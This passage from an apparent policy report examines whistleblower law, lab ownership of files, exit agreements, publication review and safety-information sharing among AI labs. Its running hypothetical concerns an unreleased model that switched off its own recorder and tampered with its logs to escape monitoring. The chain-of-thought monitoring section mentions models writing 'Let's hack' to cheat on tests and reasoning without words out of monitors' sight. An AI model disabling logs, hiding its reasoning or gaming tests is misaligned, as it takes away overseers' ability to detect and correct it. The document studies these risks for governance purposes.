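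Whistleblowers in Europe can also seek protection under human rights law. Raphaël Halet, who worked for the accounting firm PwC in Luxembourg, gave a journalist confidential tax documents about its clients, and Luxembourg's courts fined him €1,000. In 2023, more than a decade after he took the documents, the European Court of Human Rights held that the conviction violated his freedom of expression. It accepted his choice of a journalist because the tax arrangements were legal, which left him no illegal conduct to report internally. The judges declined to define a whistleblower in general terms and weighed the circumstances of the case, so a researcher could not predict the result of her own case.

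Labs could also voluntarily let outsiders hear about such dangers. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) proposes that independent reviewers check whether labs follow their own safety rules. It warns that staff might withhold information for fear of breaching their confidentiality agreements, and suggests that managers tell them exactly what they may share.

### When the report includes the lab's files

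Ownership could matter if the researcher hands over documents as well as describing what she saw. Suppose that before she leaves, she copies the log of the trial, the code that ran it and a report she wrote about it.

Copyright applies differently to the log, the code and the report. Software wrote the log, so probably nobody holds copyright in it. The lab controls copyright in the code nearly everywhere. Copyright in the report belongs to the lab in California but not necessarily in Germany, so a Californian lab could add a copyright claim that a German lab might not have.

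The EU directive removes most of this difference. Under Article 21, copyright and trade secret claims, among others, cannot succeed against someone who makes a protected disclosure if she had reasonable grounds to think it was necessary for revealing the breach. She is also not liable for how she obtained the information, unless that was a crime in its own right, such as hacking. The directive's preamble adds that she may copy documents she had lawful access to, even if her contract makes them the company's property. French criminal law has a similar exemption for whistleblowers who take documents.

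Those rules also override her duty under German law to keep the invention secret if she cannot explain the danger without describing the training method. She would still have to leave out technical details that the authority did not need.

American law protects whistleblowers less. Section 1833(b) covers the disclosure of a trade secret, but not unlawful access to files or copyright infringement. Giving a regulator a few documents as evidence would probably be fair use, an exception to copyright, so a lab is unlikely to win a copyright claim over it. But if someone publishes the documents, the lab can usually get them taken down quickly by sending the website a copyright complaint.

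In 2003, students posted internal emails in which staff at Diebold, a voting machine maker, discussed flaws in its machines. Diebold sent copyright notices demanding that internet providers remove the emails. A federal judge in California ruled in 2004 that the company had knowingly misrepresented its rights, because publishing some of the emails was plainly lawful. Diebold paid $125,000. The ruling helps a whistleblower who can find a lawyer and wait a year, but the documents could be offline in the meantime.

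American employees take a greater risk by copying documents. In Unum v. Loftus, a 2016 Massachusetts case, an insurance employee carried boxes of company documents out of the building and gave them to his lawyer. He claimed immunity under section 1833(b), but the judge refused to dismiss Unum's claim at the outset because there was no evidence yet of what the documents contained or whether he had used them only to report a violation. The judge also ordered him to return them. Employees have to prove the immunity as a defence, so it may not help them until after months of litigation.

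Disputes over leaked files do not always involve code. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on safety at OpenAI, said the company fired him in April 2024 for leaking a planning document. He said he had removed anything sensitive before sharing it with three outside researchers. The dispute was not about who owned the document. Aschenbrenner had earlier sent board members a memo criticising OpenAI's security, but the company said his security concerns had not led to his departure.

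In practice, how she got the files matters more than who owns them. Since August 2026, she may not need to take files from a lab that sells models in Europe, because the AI Office can demand documents from it. An accurate description of the log, with its date and location, might be enough for the office to request the right one. But the lab could delete the log first or dispute that it existed.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

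OpenAI showed that a company can use a contract to silence staff without claiming ownership of what they made. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in the news site Vox that people who left OpenAI had to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. If they refused, they could lose equity they had already earned.

For many staff this was most of their wealth. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance and forecasting, left in April 2024 and refused to sign. He expected to give up about $1.7 million, by his estimate around 85% of his family's net worth. A company enforces an ordinary NDA by threatening a lawsuit that it might lose. Here the company could have kept the money without suing, and the employee would have had to go to court to recover it.

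Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote within a day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. He said he had not known of the provision and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents, some bearing his signature, that let the company cancel equity. OpenAI told former staff that it would not enforce their promises not to criticise it, unless the promises were mutual, and removed the terms from its exit papers.

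In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator, that OpenAI's agreements had also discouraged staff from reporting to the authorities. They said the agreements made employees waive federal rewards for such reports. This objection had a stronger legal basis than the one about limits on public criticism, because a federal rule forbids companies to obstruct reports to the commission.

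OpenAI was not the only lab with such terms. An Anthropic co-founder acknowledged the same month that some of his company's agreements with departing staff had included promises not to criticise it, and said Anthropic would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns. The episode also contributed to proposed legislation. In *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Senator Chuck Grassley's office cites restrictive exit agreements and NDAs at AI companies as a reason for his bill. Current and former lab employees also published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public.

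A lab that did the same today would face more legal limits, but only in some places. SB 53 would bar the agreement from stopping covered employees from reporting to officials, and the EU directive would void it for protected disclosures. Neither law bars a general promise not to criticise an employer in the press. Labs are probably still restrained mainly by embarrassment and harm to recruitment. Those pressures worked quickly in 2024 because one person was willing to lose the money, though nobody knows how many others signed and stayed quiet.

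### Retaliation claims in 2025 and 2026

In June 2026 Devin Kim sued xAI and its parent company SpaceX in a California court. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he joined xAI in 2024 and soon rose to a leading position. He alleges that his supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, rejected his attempts to introduce safety measures for Grok and fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present on safety to the company's leaders. xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

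Kim lost his job four months before SB 53 took effect, so his claim has to fit the earlier law. Under section 1102.5 he needs a violation of law, which is probably why he goes beyond arguing that Grok was dangerous and says that neglecting safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts", such as discrimination or helping to spread weapons. A court may have to decide whether a warning about violations that had not yet happened is enough.

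Whistleblowing claims are easier to bring when an established law covers the reported danger. Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the humanoid robot maker Figure AI, sued the company in November 2025. He alleged that it dismissed him days after he warned that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. Figure said it had dismissed him for poor performance. Gruendel could cite long-standing workplace safety rules, which cover machines that can injure the people working beside them.

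Two lawsuits and a few public disputes cannot show how often labs retaliate. There is more evidence from other industries. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines whistleblowers in 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. It recommends financial rewards, anonymous reporting, legal protection, advice for people who are still deciding, and enough staff to handle the reports. Because the cases include only people who spoke up, they are better evidence of what whistleblowers needed than of what would have persuaded others to report.

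Money may be a weaker incentive in AI than in those industries. A reward that would change a hospital accountant's life might be less than a year's pay for a senior AI researcher. Advice and anonymity probably matter more to senior researchers, because they will want to keep working in a field with only a few large employers.

### Ownership rules and whistleblower protection

If countries whose invention laws favour employees also had whistleblowing laws that favoured them, the effects of the two kinds of law would be hard to separate. The table compares both kinds by country, with South Korea and Switzerland added.

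| Country | First owner of an invention made in the job | Whistleblower law for private companies | Covers a danger that breaks no law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (California) | Employee, until an assignment takes effect | Section 1102.5 and SB 53 | Only catastrophic risks, for covered employees |
| Germany | Employee, then usually the employer | 2023 act based on the EU directive | Rarely |
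| Japan | Employee, unless a company rule gives it to the employer | Amended act, from December 2026 | No |
| South Korea | Employee; passes on completion if company rules provide for it | Act covering breaches of listed laws | No |
| United Kingdom | Employer | 1998 act | Yes, if it probably threatens health or safety |
| France | Employer | 2016 act, widened in 2022 | Yes, if it threatens the public interest |
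| China | Employer | No general statute | No general protection |
| Switzerland | Employer | No statute | Courts weigh each case |

There is no consistent link between who owns inventions and how well the law protects whistleblowers. Employers own inventions from the start in Britain and France, which have the two broadest whistleblowing laws, but also in the two countries with no general statute. Germany and France have opposite ownership rules, but both must meet the minimum set by the same directive. New York and California share an ownership rule, but New York protects reports of dangers that California's general law does not cover.

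The history of these laws suggests the same. Britain passed its act after inquiries into a series of disasters, including the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform, found that staff had known of dangers but had been afraid to speak or had been ignored. Inventors played no part in the debate. Eight countries are too few to rule out a weak relationship, but there is no obvious mechanism for one.

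Pay is one small link between ownership rules and whistleblowing. OpenAI could threaten departing employees because their wealth depended on terms the company had written. A German lab cannot use the hiring contract to make an inventor's statutory compensation depend on her silence, because the Employee Inventions Act bars advance agreements that leave her worse off. The researcher would keep her claim to €210,000 for the training method even if she criticised the lab the day after she left. If she also held several million euros in shares, that protection would probably not decide whether she spoke.

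## Publication and shared safety norms

Whistleblowing laws protect people who report a danger against their lab's wishes, but labs mostly learn about safety from one another through papers, tests, private agreements and staff who change jobs. Over time, these exchanges can turn one lab's habit into a norm, a practice that labs expect of each other even where no law requires it. Most of them need a lab's consent, though seldom because the lab owns the work.

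### How a practice spreads

In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind jointly published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They trained an AI system by showing people pairs of short clips of its behaviour and asking which was better. They wanted a safer way to teach goals that are hard to write down. The technique later helped OpenAI turn its language models into ChatGPT, and all the leading labs have since used versions of it.

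The researchers needed permission from both labs to publish. Once the method was published, nobody needed permission to use it, because a published method is no longer a trade secret and copyright does not cover methods. Two of the researchers also took their experience to other labs. Dario Amodei left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic, and Jan Leike moved from DeepMind to OpenAI and then to Anthropic.

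Company policies can spread in the same way. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy setting out which tests and safeguards it would require as its models became more capable. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. California now requires the largest developers to publish such a framework.

| Route | Who has to agree | Where the power to refuse comes from |
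|---|---|---|
| Paper by a lab's staff | The lab | NDA, trade secret law and lab policy, plus copyright where the lab owns the text |
| Joint paper by staff of several labs | Each lab, for its own staff | The same |
| Tests of another lab's model | The lab that provides the model | Control of access and terms of use |
| Private sharing between labs | Each company | Trade secret law and contracts between the companies |
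| Open letter that reveals no secrets | Nobody, unless a signatory has promised not to criticise the lab | Contract |
| Practices that staff take to a new job | Nobody, if they are general skill | Trade secret law and NDA, for anything more specific |

The researcher who moved to a rival can take some safety practices with her. If she learned at the old lab how to test a model for deception, she may use that skill in her new job, but she may not bring the old lab's secret test questions. The trial result is a harder case. She could suggest that her new employer check whether its models tamper with their own logs, which is a sensible precaution for any lab, but she would probably break her NDA if she explained why she had thought of it.

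### Getting a paper past the lab

A lab can refuse to let a researcher publish a draft on her training method because the method is secret and she has agreed to follow the lab's rules. If the lab owns the text, it could also object as the copyright holder, but it rarely needs to.

Reviews of this kind began as checks for secrets but now cover more. In 2020 the Reuters journalists Dave and Dastin reported that Google, which already checked papers for trade secrets, had added a review for "sensitive topics". A senior manager told researchers to "take great care to strike a positive tone" in a study of content recommendation technology. Trade secret law gives a company good reason to remove a secret formula from a paper, but it has no bearing on tone, which is purely a matter of the employer's preference.

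According to Nolan, the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a tougher review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. Rivals matched OpenAI's o1 with their own reasoning models in less than six months, so such an embargo can outlast a lab's lead. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing.

The same newspaper report suggests that the lab held back more than valuable methods. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, former researchers said the lab had also withheld work that showed Google's own models performing worse, and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. These accounts come from people who have left, but they matter for safety because outsiders may need papers on a model's weaknesses.

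Meta made a similar change in 2025. The Information's *A Meta Change on Publishing Research Causes a Stir in Its AI Group* reported that FAIR, the company's research lab, would have to put its papers through an additional review. FAIR's co-founder Yann LeCun was annoyed enough to wonder aloud to colleagues whether he should resign as chief scientist. That November, he announced that he was leaving. heise's *FAIR* reported that a Meta spokesperson denied the company had prevented anyone from publishing.

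Publication limits contributed to at least one departure from OpenAI. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Brundage explained why he was resigning in October 2024 after more than six years, most recently as an adviser on how ready the company and the world were for advanced AI. He had helped write several versions of OpenAI's publication policy and thought some limits were reasonable in industry, but the company's had become too much for him. He also wanted to be independent and felt he had already given OpenAI most of the advice he had to give.

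A lab can put pressure on people even when it has no legal power to stop their papers. Fortune (2024) reported that Sam Altman had criticised Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, for co-writing a safety paper that implicitly criticised the company. Toner worked at a university research centre, so she did not need OpenAI's consent to publish.

DeepMind made about half of the research and advanced engineering hires in Europe, Africa and the Middle East in 2022–23 but less than a fifth three years later. The head of Zeki Data told Nolan that this decline coincided with stricter review of publications. But 60% of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, and they are unlikely to have moved mainly in order to publish, because those companies also keep much of their core work secret. Review may matter more to those who founded their own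 companies.

People at AI labs disagree about what secrecy achieves. Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, told Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, that commercial pressure had made companies less open, which was "a shame" but understandable. Albergotti thought Hassabis saw this as a brake on progress. Staff at leading labs commonly told Albergotti that people change companies so fast that the research might as well be public. If the staff are right, unpublished methods still reach the big rivals but not academics, small companies and independent safety researchers.

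### Publishing without the lab's consent

In France and Germany the researcher, not the lab, is the author of her draft paper. Authors there keep their moral rights even when someone else holds the right to exploit the work. Moral rights include the right to be named and the right to decide whether and how to make the work public. A researcher might hope to use the second right to release a paper her lab does not want published.

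She would almost certainly fail. The right concerns her text, but her lab objects to her revealing the method the text describes, which trade secret law and her contract protect separately. In Germany, publishing would also break her duty of secrecy under section 24 of the Employee Inventions Act. German lawyers also generally assume that an employee who hands over work she was hired to write has agreed to let her employer decide when to publish it.

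Co-authors are a further obstacle, because AI papers often have dozens of them, and in both countries they generally have to decide on publication together. A French lab may not need to consult them if the text counts as a "collective work", one that a company initiates, directs and publishes under its own name. The company then holds the copyright, and France's highest civil court has accepted that the company can also hold the moral rights.

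Moral rights are therefore more useful for stopping publication than for forcing it. A researcher could object if the lab put her name to a draft she considered misleading. Researchers in the United States and Britain have less protection. American moral rights cover only certain works of visual art, and the British right to be named does not bind an employer that owns the copyright in its employee's work.

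German university staff have a right to publish without their employer's consent. Section 42 of the Employee Inventions Act, in the DPMA translation, lets them disclose a service invention in their teaching or research if they tell the university in good time, normally two months ahead. The secrecy duty in section 24 does not apply to such a disclosure. The notice gives the university time to apply for a patent before the invention becomes public.

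Section 42 also exempts an inventor from reporting her invention to the university if she declines to disclose it on grounds of academic freedom, but she must report it at once if she later decides to publish. If the university claims the invention, she may still use it in her own teaching and research.

If the researcher had devised her training method at a German university, she could have given notice in March and presented it in May. Section 42 covers only university employees, so it does not apply to her at a company, or to staff at the Max Planck institutes. Some AI professors also work part-time for labs, but the ordinary rules apply to what they invent as lab employees. Academics who take a company's money or data often sign separate agreements that limit what they may publish.

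### A joint paper on written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which lets a second program check the text for signs of misbehaviour. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that labs should try to keep this possible. Of the 41 authors, 11 worked at Google DeepMind, six at OpenAI, five at Anthropic and one each at Meta and Amazon. Most of the others came from government, universities and safety organisations.

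The argument is that a model can do only a limited amount of computation in a single step, so on a hard enough task it has to use the written text as working memory, and a monitor can read some of its reasoning there. Models that cheat on tests have written "Let's hack", for example. But a developer could accidentally lose this ability to monitor reasoning by training a model to make its reasoning look harmless, or by adopting a design that lets the model reason without words.

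Korbak and colleagues asked labs to develop standard measures of how far a monitor can rely on a model's reasoning, and to publish the results in system cards, the documents that labs release with new models. They also wanted labs to consider these scores when deciding whether to train or release a model. For instance, a lab might go back to an earlier version if the reasoning became harder to read during training.

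The authors state in a footnote that the views are their own and not necessarily those of their institutions, so no lab promised anything. Labs probably found the paper easy to approve because it relies largely on published research and reveals no lab's training methods. Following its advice could cost a lab money, though, if a rival's unreadable model was cheaper or better, so labs have a reason to want a shared norm and not just a private policy.

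*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, builds on the paper. It provides a prompt that anyone can give to a capable language model to score whether a person could follow a model's reasoning and whether that reasoning covers what was needed to reach the answer. Any lab can use this measure without asking DeepMind. The measure came out six months after reports of DeepMind's stricter review, so that review evidently did not stop all safety research.

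By October 2026 the opportunity looked weaker. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) notes that recent models can increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, which casts doubt on this kind of monitoring. It reports that developers can improve monitoring by explicitly training models to reason in ways monitors can use. Researchers still have to establish whether the gains survive more training and deliberate attempts at evasion. A norm against damaging readable reasoning may therefore already be too weak on its own.

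### Testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's publicly released models and published the results. According to OpenAI (2025), Anthropic's Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in tests of whether they made things up. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often but gave more false answers. The Claude models were better at protecting secrets contained in their instructions, but worse at resisting some attempts to trick them into breaking their rules.

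The scores do not rank the two labs fairly. In one test, OpenAI replayed conversations that its human testers had designed to exploit weaknesses in OpenAI's models, so the test could miss weaknesses that only Claude had. The exercise was more valuable for showing each lab what it had not thought to test. OpenAI said that Anthropic had covered some areas that OpenAI had not prioritized.

Neither lab needed the other's weights or code. OpenAI accessed the Claude models through the same interface customers use. But both companies relaxed some of the safeguards around their models so that the tests could run, which only the company providing a model can do. Consent to publish also mattered. Each company had agreed in advance to have its faults made public, whereas former DeepMind staff said their lab had held back findings about OpenAI's models.

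The agreement covered models that customers could already use, and by the time the results came out, OpenAI had replaced its own models with GPT-5. The exercise would not have covered a trial like the one the researcher saw, in which an unreleased model switched off its recorder.

### Private sharing through the Frontier Model Forum

Labs can also share information with each other that they don't want to publish. Leading AI companies founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they all signed an agreement to share information about risks, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

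The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) sets out the terms on which members may share three kinds of information: flaws in models, such as ways around their safeguards; threats, such as attempts to break into models; and dangerous capabilities, including the ability to help with weapons or act autonomously. A company that receives the information may use it only for listed safety and security purposes. For example, it could use a rival's warning about a way around safeguards to repair its own, but not to improve its products.

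Each company in effect lifts its own secrecy for a narrow purpose, but the information can remain a trade secret because the exchange is confidential. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported in February 2026 that members had shared security flaws, collections of ways to get past safeguards, and safety protocols. The Forum planned to try the arrangement with other frontier developers. In May it said the sharing had led to concrete improvements but gave no figures. A commenter in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* points out that the full agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether or how members enforce it. The same commenter thinks lawyers and press officers might let other labs see research that they would never approve for the public.

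The trial result could fit the third category, since a model that disables its own recorder is acting autonomously in a worrying way. But only the old lab could share it, and it would be free not to. Even if it did, regulators and the public would not learn of the result. The Forum argues taking part should not trigger a legal duty to report, because companies would then share less. It also thinks minor incidents and near misses usually belong in voluntary channels. This approach is sensible if members are candid with one another, but it would leave officials unaware of many early warnings.

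### The "right to warn" letter

In June 2024 thirteen people published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI, and two were current or former employees of Google DeepMind. They asked AI companies not to punish or silence people for criticism about risks, to set up anonymous channels for concerns, and to let staff raise concerns publicly as long as they protected trade secrets. Their boldest request was that companies not retaliate against anyone who made confidential information about risks public after other channels had failed.

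The letter contained no secrets, so the signatories did not need permission unless they had promised not to criticise their employer. OpenAI had told former staff weeks earlier that it would not enforce most such promises. Even so, the four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously, which suggests they feared losing their jobs more than being sued.

Some of the norm the letter asked for has become law. For example, SB 53 requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel. The labs never jointly accepted the letter's request on confidential information.

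### What labs disclose

The average score in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 to 40, and the index also shows how unevenly companies disclose. Wan and colleagues gave IBM 95 points out of 100 and xAI 14. Both are American companies that obtain their employees' inventions by contract. Of the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI scored highest in 2023 and lowest in 2025, although the rules on who owns their employees' work had not changed.

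Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that companies were most secretive about training data, computing power and how people use their models. They were more willing to report tests of capabilities and risks, but often gave too little detail for anyone to repeat the tests. The five Frontier Model Forum members in the index all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low ranking but gain little from a high one. Some companies have stopped cooperating, and the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30% in a year.

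Seven experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 AI Safety Index, and Anthropic led in five of six areas, according to Krishan (2026) in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*. The grades reflect how companies behave as well as what they publish, so they can't show whether disclosure has recovered since 2025.

### Whether strong employer rights help or prevent publication

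A lab with secure rights may publish more readily, because it has less reason to fear that the inventor will use a claim to the work to extract better terms. Armstrong and colleagues found some sign of this in patent applications, but from very few cases. The Frontier Model Forum offers better support, since its members share information partly because their agreement protects their intellectual property and limits what rivals may do with the information. But that protection comes from a contract, which would work equally well in Germany or California.

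Labs can stop their researchers from publishing, as the reviews at Google and Meta show, but strong ownership rights add little to that power. In Germany and France, a researcher holds the copyright in her paper, and her lab can still forbid her to publish it.

Google DeepMind's history is a problem for both views. British law has given the lab its employees' inventions from the start, yet DeepMind published freely for years before it became more restrictive. OpenAI's history is similar under a different ownership rule. It described GPT-3's size and training data in detail in 2020, then withheld both for GPT-4 in 2023, citing competition and safety. In both cases competition grew while the ownership rule stayed the same.

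Labs are more open about safety findings than about ways to make models more capable, but the two overlap. The 2017 paper on human preferences was safety research whose method became a commercial technique, and a lab that discovered something similar today might well embargo it. Labs also seem less likely to release safety findings that embarrass them, even when those findings contain no valuable method.

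If the researcher asked her old lab for permission today, it would probably refuse or delay the paper on cheaper training, because every rival could use the method. It might well approve a paper on how to detect models that tamper with their logs, especially if she tested the technique on models already on sale. It would be least likely to let her publish the log of its own trial, which would help rivals little but show that one of its models had escaped its monitoring.
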